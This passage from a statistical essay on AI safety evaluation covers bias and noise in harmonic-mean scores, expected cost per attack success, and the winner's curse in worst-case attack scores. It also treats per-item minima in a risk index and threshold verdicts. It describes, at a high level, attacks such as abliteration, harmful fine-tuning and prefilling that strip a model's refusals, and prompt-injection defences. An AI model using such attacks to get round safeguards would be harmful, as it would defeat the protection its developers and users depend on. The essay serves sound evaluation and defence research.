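Compliance is 100 minus the rate of needless refusals, because the formula requires that higher be better for every component. The fully trained 4-billion-parameter model scores 98.87, 94.00 and 79.06 on the three components. Its H-avg of 89.82 is close to the plain mean of 90.64 because no component is very weak.

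The number of cases behind each score varies widely:

| Score | Safety cases | Usefulness cases | Runs per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU-HM | 720 attacks per model, 80 in each of nine scenarios | The user's own tasks in the same scenarios | 1 |
| HS | 176 harmful tasks | 176 benign tasks | Apparently 1 |
| H-avg | 12,923 prompts in five datasets | 3,024 harmless prompts and 15,221 reasoning questions | 1, except 16 and 8 for two mathematics datasets |

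(The HS entries are inferred from published refusal percentages, which are all multiples of 1/176.)

With counts this large, the harmonic mean introduces very little bias. The bias is about 0.04 percentage points for the AgentAntibody defence with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark that supplies 320 of the 720 attacks. A short test of this defence would still be misleading, because the defence learns from each attack. Its average attack success rate fell from 35.0% after five attacks per scenario to 6.1% after 80, so a test with only five would mostly measure the defence before it had learned anything.

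### Why the weak component carries the noise

The sensitivity of a score to a component is the rate at which the score changes as that component changes. Differentiating 2ab/(a + b) gives

- sensitivity to a: 2b²/(a + b)²
- sensitivity to b: 2a²/(a + b)²

The score's sensitivity to each component depends on the square of the *other* component. In the running example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the sensitivity is 0.02 to the strong component and 1.62 to the weak one. Noise in the weak component therefore affects the score 81 times as much as equal noise in the strong one. This ratio is always (a/b)².

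With five trials per component, each observed rate would have a standard error of 0.134. Multiplying that by each component's sensitivity shows that the weak component contributes about 0.217 to the score's standard error and the strong one about 0.003.

Published scores show the same effect. MELON's 3.5% task success rate is consistent with 7 completed tasks out of 200. That rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, which leads to a standard error of 2.4 points in the overall score of 6.8. Noise in the share of attacks stopped has little effect on the score.

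When the components are closer together, they contribute more evenly to the noise, but the noise can still be as large as the differences researchers report. Sun and colleagues found that letting their base guard model reason before answering lowered HS from 71.75 to 69.68. With 176 tasks of each kind, each score could have a standard error of up to 3 points, though using the same tasks for both settings probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Wang and colleagues report an H-avg of 89.82 for their reinforcement-learning method and 89.21 for the standard one. One reasoning dataset, with 198 questions asked once, could by itself add 0.3 points to the standard error of each figure.

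### Every outcome of five trials

Suppose again that the evaluator knows the strong rate of 0.9 exactly and estimates the weak rate from five trials. The true score is 0.18.

| Successes | Probability | Observed weak rate | Plug-in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0.2 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0.4 | 0.554 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.6 | 0.720 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.05% | 0.8 or 1 | 0.847 or 0.947 |
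| Average | | 0.1 | 0.154 |

The plug-in score is zero in 59% of evaluations and at least 0.327 in the rest. Its bias is −0.026, about 14% of the true score. Its standard error is 0.196, which is larger than the true score, so the error in a single evaluation comes much more from noise than from bias.

The score's second derivative with respect to the weak component is −4a²/(a + b)³, or −3.24, so the second-order formula gives a bias of −0.029, close to the exact −0.026. For the geometric mean of the same pair, the formula underestimated the size of the bias by more than a third.

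The plug-in score is less biased with the harmonic mean than with the geometric mean because the harmonic mean is nearly linear near zero, and a linear score would have no bias. The geometric mean rises infinitely steeply from zero, while the harmonic mean starts with a slope of 2 and bends gently. Some bias remains because five trials can't produce an observed rate between 0 and 0.2. As the weak rate approaches zero, the plug-in score averages about 18% below the true score.

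Uncertainty about the strong component barely changes the average score, which falls from 0.154 to 0.153 if that component also has only five trials. When the components are equal, uncertainty about both matters. With two true rates of 0.5 and five trials each, the score averages 0.445 instead of 0.5.

### Adding a small constant

An evaluator may want to add a small constant to the formula, because a score of exactly zero looks like proof of total failure. Adding it to the denominator, a + b, only prevents division by zero when both rates are zero, so the 59% of evaluations with no successes would still score zero.

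Adding the constant to the observed weak rate does remove the zeros. The table shows what happens in the running example:

| Constant | Score after no successes | Average score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.154 | −0.026 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.156 | −0.024 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.171 | −0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.235 | +0.055 |

With no successes, the score is about twice the constant. In more than half of all evaluations, the published number would therefore reflect the evaluator's choice of constant and give almost no information about the model.

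A constant of 0.0155 removes the bias here only because the true weak rate is 0.1. If the true rate were 0.01, the same constant would give an average score of 0.046 instead of the correct 0.020. An evaluator would therefore need to know the success rate already to choose the right constant. A related fix is to add pseudo-counts, which are imaginary successes and failures, to the data. Their influence fades as trials accumulate.

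### Expected cost per success

The reciprocal of a success rate is the average number of attempts per success. Multiplying it by the cost of an attempt gives the average cost of a success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes this measure and calls it expected cost per success. To estimate it, the evaluator divides the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker will pay only $100 on average for a success if each attempt costs $1.

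Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can try many targets and lose little by failing. It fits less well when a failed attempt would alert the defenders of one particular target. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) also argues for taking cost into account, noting that security evaluations usually measure peak offensive ability under generous budgets.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommended considering expected cost per successful solve in reports, alongside the success rate at a fixed budget. A low success rate can still matter if attackers can afford to keep trying.

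The estimate is harder to interpret than it looks, because the number of successes is in the denominator. Suppose each run costs $10 and the true success rate is 0.1, so the true cost per success is $100:

| Runs | Expected successes | Chance of no successes | Highest possible figure | Average figure when there is at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% | $50 | $45 |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | $100 | $78 |
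| 20 | 2 | 12% | $200 | $115 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | $500 | $126 |
| 200 | 20 | Almost none | $2,000 | $105 |

Three things can go wrong:

- **No successes.** The formula divides by zero, so there is no estimate. Irregular advises evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since $10,000 without a success means far more than $2. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes a similar limit for the cost of reaching a fixed score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score.
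- **Very few successes.** The figure can't exceed the money spent. With five runs the evaluator has spent $50, so every figure is at most half the true cost. An attack then looks cheaper than it is.
- **Plenty of successes.** The figure is too high on average, because the reciprocal curves upward. The second-order formula puts the excess at (1 − p)/(np) of the true cost, where p is the success rate and n the number of runs. For small success rates, this is about one divided by the expected number of successes. The attack looks somewhat more expensive than it is.

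### What the published costs can support

Irregular gives two example challenges from its tests of a leading model. The first involved a misused cryptographic scheme, and the second involved moving between machines on a network and exploiting an already disclosed flaw. The published figures imply about 59 runs per success for the first and 24 for the second, but Irregular doesn't say how many times it ran either one. It says evaluators typically run a test a few dozen or a hundred times, which would mean only one to four successes per challenge.

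The intervals below illustrate the 95% range for the true cost if each figure came from one success or from ten, assuming the average cost of a run is known. They are not estimates from Irregular's data.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Published cost per success | Range if 1 success | Range if 10 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | $42 to $8,900 | $120 to $470 |
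| Network and known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | $190 to $38,000 | $530 to $2,000 |

Irregular considers attacks costing up to $1,000 affordable for the attackers it has in mind. The $224 figure would clearly support calling an attack on the first challenge affordable if it were based on ten successes, but not if it were based on one. The $965 figure would not settle the question in either case.

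Averaging over several challenges creates another problem, because the average can leave out challenges the model never solved. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2-Codex, with an average cost per success of $5.90 for vulnerability research, $32.80 for simulated network attacks and $17.90 for evading detection. These averages cover only solved challenges, and the addendum says only that Irregular ran each challenge "multiple times".

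Leaving out unsolved challenges can hide the expensive ones. For example, two challenges that cost $10 per run and have success rates of 0.5 and 0.02 have true costs per success of $20 and $500, an average of $260. With five runs each, the harder challenge goes unsolved in 90% of evaluations and is left out of the average. Any challenge the model does solve has a measured cost per success of at most $50, so the published average can never exceed $50.

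Average cost per success can be hard to compare between models that solve different challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of its multi-stage challenges than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success, but gives neither costs nor run counts. If each average covers only the challenges that model solved, the two averages cover different sets. Comparing costs only on challenges that both models solved would be fairer, but it would leave out GPT-5.5's extra successes.

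Cost per success also depends on the budget for each run. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult challenges it first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and later rises, because the extra money goes to runs that are already beyond recovery. They suggest looking for the lowest point on this curve to avoid overestimating the cost. With few successes, however, that point may be low partly by luck.

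Prices also change. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests publishing token counts next to dollar amounts.

### Running until a fixed number of successes

With a fixed number of runs, no formula can estimate 1/p without bias for every success rate p, because the expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in p and 1/p is not. An evaluator can avoid this bias by instead running trials until the model has succeeded r times, with r chosen in advance.

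Running trials until there are r successes, then dividing the total cost by r, gives an unbiased estimate of the expected cost per success. Let w be the average number of trials up to and including the first success, where each trial succeeds with probability p. The first trial always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the wait starts again. So w = 1 + (1 − p)w, which gives w = 1/p. Waiting for r successes takes r/p trials on average. If every trial costs m dollars, the average total cost is rm/p, and dividing by r gives m/p, the true expected cost per success.

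Wald's identity extends the argument from equal costs to varying ones, provided the trials are independent and the average cost and success rate stay the same throughout. This matters because successful runs often stop early and so cost less. In Irregular's network challenge, a successful run cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs.

The precision depends mainly on the number of successes. The standard error is √((1 − p)/r) of the true cost, or roughly 1/√r when successes are rare:

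| Successes to wait for | Standard error, as a share of the true cost | Expected spending on the $224 challenge | Expected spending on the $965 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 100% | $224 | $965 |
| 10 | About 31% | $2,240 | $9,650 |
| 100 | About 10% | $22,400 | $96,500 |

(The spending figures take Irregular's published costs as true.)

The drawback is that the evaluator can't know the total cost in advance. With a success rate of 0.1, five successes take 50 trials on average, but about one evaluation in 40 will need more than 100. If the model can't do the task at all, the evaluation never ends. A spending limit prevents this, but the cost estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because some evaluations will stop before reaching the target number of successes.

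Changing the stopping rule also changes which estimate is unbiased. If the evaluator stops at the first success and the true success rate is 0.1, successes divided by trials averages 0.26, because every evaluation ends on a success. If the target is r successes, with r at least 2, leaving out the final trial removes this bias, so (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, where N is the total number of trials. The unbiased pass@k formula assumes a fixed number of trials, so it needs adjustment when the evaluator stopped on a success.

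## Minima and maxima over attacks or tasks

Expected cost per success describes one attack at a time. An attacker who can choose between several will use whichever works best, so evaluators who test a range of attacks often report the highest success rate, or the lowest score on a scale where higher means safer. An average would be misleading. If nine attacks never work and one always does, the average success rate is 10%, but anyone who knows the working attack succeeds every time.

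A worst-case score based on a few trials can be badly wrong. Luck can make the top-scoring attack look stronger than it is, and the evaluator may never have tried the strongest one.

### How luck inflates the best attack

Suppose ten attacks each succeed 30% of the time and the evaluator gives each of them five trials. Each attack's observed rate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages 62%. In 83% of evaluations, at least one attack succeeds three times or more, so the reported maximum is at least 60%. Statisticians call this error the winner's curse. It occurs because choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance.

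The table shows what the highest observed rate averages when every attack has a true success rate of 30%.

| Number of attacks | 5 trials each | 20 trials each | 80 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 36% | 33% |
| 10 | 62% | 46% | 38% |
| 50 | 78% | 54% | 42% |

Testing more attacks increases the error, but each added attack increases it by less. Running more trials reduces the error, but quadrupling the trials only halves it. With a smooth rule such as the harmonic mean, quadrupling the trials cuts the bias to about a quarter. The maximum improves more slowly here because the attacks have equal true rates, and the maximum is not smooth at such ties.

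For tied attacks, the excess is roughly the standard error of one observed rate times a constant, κ, which depends on the number of attacks. κ is 0.56 for two attacks, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. With ten attacks, five trials each and a standard error of 0.205, the excess is 1.54 × 0.205, or about 32 percentage points.

Real attacks differ in strength, which reduces the error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let e be the standard error of each observed score and s the standard deviation of the true scores. The observed scores then have a spread of √(s² + e²), so the winner leads the average candidate by about κ√(s² + e²). Noise accounts for a share e²/(s² + e²) of that lead. Multiplying the two gives

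overstatement ≈ κ × e²/√(s² + e²)

If the true rates vary as much as the noise does, the overstatement in the example falls from 32 points to about 22. The formula assumes that the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed. Errors that all candidates share add noise but no bias. For example, if the evaluator tests every attack on the same requests, an unusually easy set raises all the rates and doesn't change which attack scores highest.

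The error nearly vanishes when one attack succeeds far more often than the others. With one attack at 70%, nine at 10% and five trials each, the highest observed rate averages 70.7%. The error is much larger when the lead is smaller. If the best attack works 50% of the time and the other nine 30%, the highest observed rate averages 67%, 17 points too high.

The same random variation lowers an observed minimum. If a model succeeds at each of ten tasks 30% of the time, the lowest observed rate with five trials per task averages only 3%, because at least one task shows no success in 84% of evaluations. An evaluator who used that minimum to describe the model's capability would greatly understate it.

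### Attacks nobody tried

The highest true success rate among the tested attacks is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. In Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests, leaving out the adaptive PAIR search would have cut the worst-case success rate found for one system by more than half.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. The paper tests defences against abliteration, in which someone who has a model's weights edits them to remove its tendency to refuse. Its harm score measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's own defence, also called INSEP, the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.146 under the worst abliteration attack, but 0.717 after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, which retrains the weights instead of editing them. The undefended model scored 0.727.

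Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and leave it out of their main comparison, partly because no defence they tested did much to stop it. This is reasonable for comparing defences against abliteration. But for someone deciding whether to release the weights, 0.717 is closer to the true worst case, and an even stronger attack may exist.

Selection error makes the reported worst case too high, and missing a stronger attack makes it too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. In the example with ten attacks at 30%, the evaluator reports 62% on average. If an untried attack works 90% of the time, that report is 28 points too low. If no better attack exists, it is 32 points too high. The evaluator cannot tell from the results which case applies.

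Running more trials of each attack brings the reported figure down towards 30%. This is the right figure if no better attack exists, but it is further from the truth if one does. Adding attacks may uncover a stronger one, but it also makes it more likely that some attack scores high by luck.

An evaluator can estimate the selection error from the number of attacks, the number of trials and the spread of the results, but can't do a similar calculation for an attack that nobody has thought of. Leaving the selection error in place as a safety margin doesn't work, because its size would depend on the number of trials rather than the strength of the untried attacks. It makes more sense to correct the selection error and state which attacks the evaluation covered.

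### Mean and maximum harm in the INSEP study

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models using five attacks. Four attacks edit the model's weights. The fifth, prefilling, writes the opening words of the model's answer so that the model seems to have already agreed.

The overall score for each defence is the product of three numbers: one minus the harm score, the lowest of three measures of answer quality, and the share of the original model's knowledge-test accuracy that remains. The quality measures matter because a broken model that produces gibberish also scores low on harm. Brugere and colleagues calculate the overall score twice, once with the average harm over the five attacks ("breadth") and once with the maximum ("exposure").

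Using maximum instead of average harm lowers INSEP's overall score by 7%, compared with an average reduction of 36%. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The means and the drops in overall score can be calculated from the published harm scores.

| Defence | Mean harm | Maximum harm | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 6% |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10% |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.60 | 38% |
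| LAT | 0.35 | 0.86 | 79% |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.77 | 63% |
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 69% |
| RR | 0.52 | 0.91 | 81% |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.85 | 50% |

ART and LAT look equally good on average, but LAT nearly fails against its worst attack. AMRA has the lowest harm both on average and against its worst attack, mainly because it damages the model, which directly answers only about half the questions.

Luck probably explains little of the gap between mean and maximum, because the worst attack usually scored well above the next one. For LAT, an automated tool called Heretic scored 0.86 and the next attack scored 0.61. Each figure also pools results from repeated training runs of the defence, and three of the five attacks used several random seeds.

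The attacks still contain a small selection effect. Three of them choose which layer of the model to edit by trying each candidate layer on 40 prompts from the same set later used to measure harm. The chosen edit could therefore look slightly stronger than it would on new prompts.

### From item minima to grades

Taking one maximum over five well-measured attacks is fairly safe, but taking a separate minimum for every test item is much riskier because each minimum rests on very few runs. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses per-item minima in a public index of 18 models. The index covers the four systemic risks named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It comes from EuroSafeAI, an independent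 project, and is not an official EU tool.

The pipeline uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and builds its worst-case score in five steps:

1. The model answers each item under five conditions. Four of them reword the request, change its tone, reframe it or ask the model to reconsider, and the fifth places the request in an invented workplace scenario. Each condition yields one score. The original wording doesn't count, since models may have seen it in training.
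2. The lowest of the five scores becomes the item's score.
3. The pipeline averages these minima over all the items in a risk category.
4. A weighted geometric mean combines the safety score s with the model's general capability c, as s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w. The user sets the weight w.
5. The result becomes one of fifteen grades, from F− to A+.

The large bias comes from taking the minimum within each item. Suppose every answer is either safe (100) or unsafe (0), and a model is safe 95% of the time under every condition. Its true worst-condition safety rate is then 95%. But all five answers to an item are safe only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the average item minimum is 77. The score is 18 points too low even though no condition is worse than any other.

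The 77 estimates how often the model stays safe through one attempt at each of the five conditions, but a reader could easily mistake it for the safety rate under the worst condition.

In the published results, worst-case scores are 14.8 to 36.6 points below the averages. Some of this drop must reflect real weaknesses under particular conditions and some could be chance, but one score per condition isn't enough to separate the two. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72.4, yet Llama's worst-case score is 35.8 and Gemma's is 50.3. Llama's answers to a given item evidently vary more between conditions, which may be because it is more sensitive to wording or just more random. Running the identical prompt several times would help to show which.

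Grading mistakes also accumulate. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as unsafe, about 10% of items that were safe throughout will get at least one false mark, which makes their minimum score too low. Some of the lowest scores may also belong to rewritten requests that had changed in meaning, since a human rater judged that 83% of a sample of 96 rewrites still tested the same harm as the original.

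The later steps add little bias of their own, because averaging over many items removes most of the noise, but they pass on the earlier bias. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 87.9 on average and 73.1 in the worst case. With equal weights and an illustrative capability score of 50, the geometric means are 66.3 and 60.5. The difference shrinks from 15 points to 6 because capability carries half the weight. If capability carried all the weight, the model's behaviour would not affect the result. The published grades are consistent with bands about 6.7 points wide, so with no weight on capability, an 18-point drop caused purely by chance would lower a model's grade by two or three steps.

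Adding items to the benchmark would not reduce this bias, as with other curved rules applied within each task. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulation in *Certified Interface Aliases*. They wanted to know how much a system that checks reasoning about images would gain by choosing the best of four actions, such as stopping or looking again, for each item instead of always taking the same action. In the simulated data, the best action did not depend on the item, so the true gain was zero. Picking the highest measured gain for each item produced an estimate of 0.125 with 80 items and 0.128 with 1,200. A bootstrap interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the items, excluded zero in every simulated run.

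### Choosing on some trials and measuring on others

The winner's curse arises because the evaluator uses the same trials to choose the worst case and to measure it. An evaluator can avoid it by dividing the trials in two, choosing the worst case on one half and measuring it on the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured every item twice in a real experiment. The estimated gain was 0.101 when they chose and scored on the same data, and 0.056 when they chose on one measurement and scored on the other.

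The EU pipeline could do the same by running every condition twice, finding the worst condition for each item in the first run, and taking that condition's score from the second. For the model that is safe 95% of the time everywhere, this would give an average of 95 instead of 77.

An evaluator can also retest only the attack that appears best. After five trials of each of ten attacks, the evaluator might run 50 more trials of that one. This doubles the total number of trials, but the new trials alone give an estimate of that attack's success rate with no selection bias and a standard error of 7 percentage points or less.

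Both methods estimate the success rate of the attack that the evaluator selected, which may not be the strongest one tested. In the earlier example, with one attack at 50%, nine at 30%, and five trials each, the 50% attack is selected only about 32% of the time if ties are broken at random. A retest of the selected attack therefore averages 36%, which is 14 points below the true maximum, whereas the uncorrected maximum was 17 points above it. When a high rate means danger, the retest understates that danger on average. Retesting several of the leading attacks would reduce this problem.

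Such corrections are more important with automated attackers because they generate many candidate prompts and keep those that score best. Hu and Tang studied the same kind of loop with a harmless aim, having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving arithmetic problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on the same small set of items and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items not used in the selection.

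In their preregistered runs, loops that selected on 16 items ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the separate items. With 256 selection items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Their model, adjusted for the loop accepting only apparent improvements, also predicted the size of the error for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 items, the predicted average was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

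Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically about 6 points off. A stricter loop, which chose a version on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half, didn't produce better final instructions than the simple loop.

### Corrections without new trials

When new runs cost too much, an evaluator can estimate the selection error by resampling existing data. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does this for public leaderboards, where many models attempt the same tasks and the model with the highest score ranks first.

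The ordinary bootstrap draws thousands of new task sets from the original tasks, with replacement, each the same size as the original. It fails near ties because its sets are drawn as if a small gap in the observed scores were real, even if luck produced the gap. Xu and colleagues therefore draw smaller sets, with 268 tasks each for a benchmark of 500. Smaller sets are noisier, so close competitors can change places, much as they would on a new benchmark.

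For each smaller set, the method finds the winner and subtracts its score on all 500 tasks from its score on that set. It averages these differences and multiplies the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because the full benchmark is less noisy. The result estimates how much of the leading score is due to luck.

On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the two leaders tied at 79.2%. The method lowers both to 78.3%, a correction larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Thirteen entries were too close to the leaders to rank with confidence. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

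To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error of a single score fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes most of the bias but leaves most of the noise.

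The method needs far more than five trials per attack, which would put four trials in each smaller set. It could work for attacks that an evaluator had tested on several hundred shared requests. As applied to leaderboards, it accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen. It uses recorded results, so it can't be used to estimate how much the scores would change if the models answered again.

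*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures a weighted average over all candidates instead of choosing a single winner. Its method, SIREN, splits the evaluation items ten times. In each split, it uses half of the items to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other half to measure the weighted average. The paper applies SIREN to prompts that automatic tools had tuned for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions.

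The uncorrected maximum exceeded a common reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning tool. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. But the comparison favours SIREN, because the reference is the value that SIREN's weighting rule would give over many splits.

SIREN's default weights would also be a poor choice for worst-case scores because they are nearly equal. A candidate that scores 10 percentage points higher gets only about 11% more weight. With nine attacks at 30% and one at 70%, the weighted score would be about 36%, close to the plain average of 34% and far from the worst case. A different setting can put more weight on the highest-scoring attack, but this makes the rule more like simply selecting the top scorer, which causes problems near ties. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on selecting the top scorer contained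 the target value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the soft weights.

### Averaging the worst few attacks

A worst-k average is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. The evaluator averages the k highest observed success rates among the attacks. The table compares the three scores for ten attacks with five trials each.

| Score | Observed average, all attacks at 30% | Standard error, all attacks at 30% | True value, one attack at 70% and nine at 10% |
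|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 30% | 6 points | 16% |
| Mean of the highest three | 52% | 10 points | 30% |
| Maximum | 62% | 14 points | 70% |

When the attacks are equally strong, averaging the highest three cuts the bias from 32 points to 22 and the standard error by about 30%, because a lucky result for one attack has less influence. The bias remains large because the evaluator still uses the same trials to choose the three attacks and to measure them. Choosing them on separate trials would remove the selection bias too.

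Averaging the three strongest attacks understates the success rate of an attacker who picks the best one when that attack is much stronger than the others. The average can be only 30% when the best attack succeeds 70% of the time. In the INSEP study, LAT's harm on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.35 over all five attacks and 0.74 over the worst two, and was 0.86 under the worst one.

Brugere and colleagues use a worst-k average to train their defence, not to score it. At each training step they measure how easily an attacker could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each layer of the model, then average the results for the k layers where this is easiest. A small k focuses training on the layers an attacker would target, and a larger k spreads it over more layers.

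A worst-k average is an appropriate score to publish when attackers choose well but not perfectly, perhaps because they can't test every attack before using one. Attackers who can test freely will find the best attack, so in that case a worst-k average should only supplement a retested maximum.

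## Thresholds and evaluations with no successes

Scores for attacks or tasks usually feed into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model needs extra safeguards before release. Anthropic, for example, treats Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. The simplest way to decide is a threshold rule, under which the model has "crossed" if its score reaches a fixed value, the line. A small error in the score can change the verdict, in either direction, only when the score is close to the line.

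### How often the category is wrong

Suppose the threshold is a success rate of at least 20% and the evaluator runs five trials. A single success is then enough to cross it. A model with a true success rate of 15% is below the threshold, but it succeeds at least once in 56% of evaluations (1 − 0.85⁵), so it is misclassified more often than not.

For n trials and a line at L, let m be the smallest whole number of successes that is at least nL. The probability that a model with true success rate p crosses is

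P(crossed) = Σ C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c), summed from c = m to c = n

This sum is called a binomial tail because it adds up one end of the binomial distribution. The probability of a wrong category is the tail if the true rate is below the line, and one minus the tail if the true rate is at or above it.

The table shows the chance of a wrong category with the line at 20%.

| True success rate | 5 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials |
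|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| 15% | 56% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 33% | 41% | 44% |
| 25% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| 30% | 17% | 11% | 4% |
| 40% | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |

More trials make verdicts much more reliable when a model's true success rate is far from the threshold, but help very little when it is close. With a 20% threshold, a model whose true rate is exactly 20% reaches it in 67% of evaluations with five trials, 59% with 20 and 56% with 50, and the figure keeps falling towards 50%. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove the same result for factories, where buyers approve a production process if a quality index reaches a fixed value such as 1.33. They also show that the range of true values with unreliable verdicts narrows only with the square root of the sample size. At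 the 20% threshold, keeping the chance of a wrong category to about 5% requires a true rate at least 6.6 points away with 100 trials, and 3.3 points away with 400.

With only a few trials, the exact wording of the rule also matters. If the observed rate must exceed 20% rather than just reach it, crossing the threshold takes two successes in five trials instead of one, and a model with a true rate of 15% crosses in 16% of evaluations instead of 56%.

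In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give a sample threshold for cyberattacks: the model succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage. With five trials, a single success gives an observed rate of 20%, which is above the threshold. A model with a true rate of 5% would therefore cross it in 23% of evaluations, and one with a true rate of 12% would fail to cross it in 53%. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to set thresholds before testing, so that experts can agree afterwards on whether a model has crossed them. With few trials, that agreement also depends on deciding in advance how many trials to run and how to treat ties and uncertainty.

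When a score is biased, extra data can make the wrong category a more likely result. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with five trials each, the average geometric mean was about 0.19, although the true value was 0.30. With a threshold of 0.25, the result would be "not crossed" almost every time. The letter grades in the EU Code of Practice pipeline can have the same problem because they are based on per-item minima.

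### When any task or every task must cross

Evaluators with several tasks also need a rule for combining the verdicts. Under an any-task rule, the model crosses if it reaches the threshold on at least one task, which suits capabilities that are each dangerous alone. Under an all-tasks rule, it must reach the threshold on every task, which suits an attack that needs all the capabilities together. These rules compare the maximum and minimum observed rates, respectively, with the threshold, so the any-task rule has the maximum's upward bias and the all-tasks rule has the minimum's downward bias.

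The table shows how often a model crosses a 20% threshold, given four tasks with five trials each and the same true success rate on every task.

| True success rate on every task | Correct verdict | Any-task rule: crosses | All-tasks rule: crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Not crossed | 64% | 0.3% |
| 15% | Not crossed | 96% | 10% |
| 25% | Crossed | 99.7% | 34% |
| 40% | Crossed | Almost 100% | 72% |

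At a true rate of 15%, the any-task rule gives a false alarm in 96% of evaluations, because one success anywhere in the 20 trials triggers it. The all-tasks rule rarely gives a false alarm, but in about two thirds of evaluations it misses a model with a true rate of 25% on every task.

Adding tasks makes both problems worse. With ten tasks and a true rate of 5% on each, the any-task rule gives a false alarm in 92% of evaluations. Gekker and colleagues recommend including overlapping tasks so that evaluators can tell whether a model was just lucky or unlucky. This helps someone who reads the results together, but under an any-task rule each extra task is another chance for a lucky success.

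One remedy is to require more successes per task. To keep false alarms under 5% for a model just below the line on all four tasks, the evaluator would have to require four successes in five trials. A model with a true success rate of 40% on every task, twice the line, would then register as crossing it in only 31% of evaluations.

Retesting works better. The evaluator could run 50 new trials of each task that crossed the threshold, and count only the tasks that also cross it on the new trials. At a true rate of 15%, this cuts the false alarm rate from 96% to 39%, but requires about 111 extra trials on average.

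### Who bears the burden of proof

Instead of comparing the observed rate with the line, an evaluator can take the uncertainty into account by using a confidence bound. This gives three possible rules:

- **Point-estimate rule:** the model counts as dangerous if the observed rate reaches the line.
- **Lower-bound rule:** the model counts as dangerous only if the lower confidence bound is above the line.
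- **Upper-bound rule:** the model counts as safe only if the upper confidence bound is below the line.

The next table gives the number of successes that each rule requires with a 20% line, using exact one-sided 95% bounds.

| Trials | Point-estimate rule: dangerous from | Lower-bound rule: dangerous from | Upper-bound rule: safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 success | 4 successes | Never safe |
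| 20 | 4 successes | 8 successes | 0 successes |
| 50 | 10 successes | 16 successes | 5 successes |
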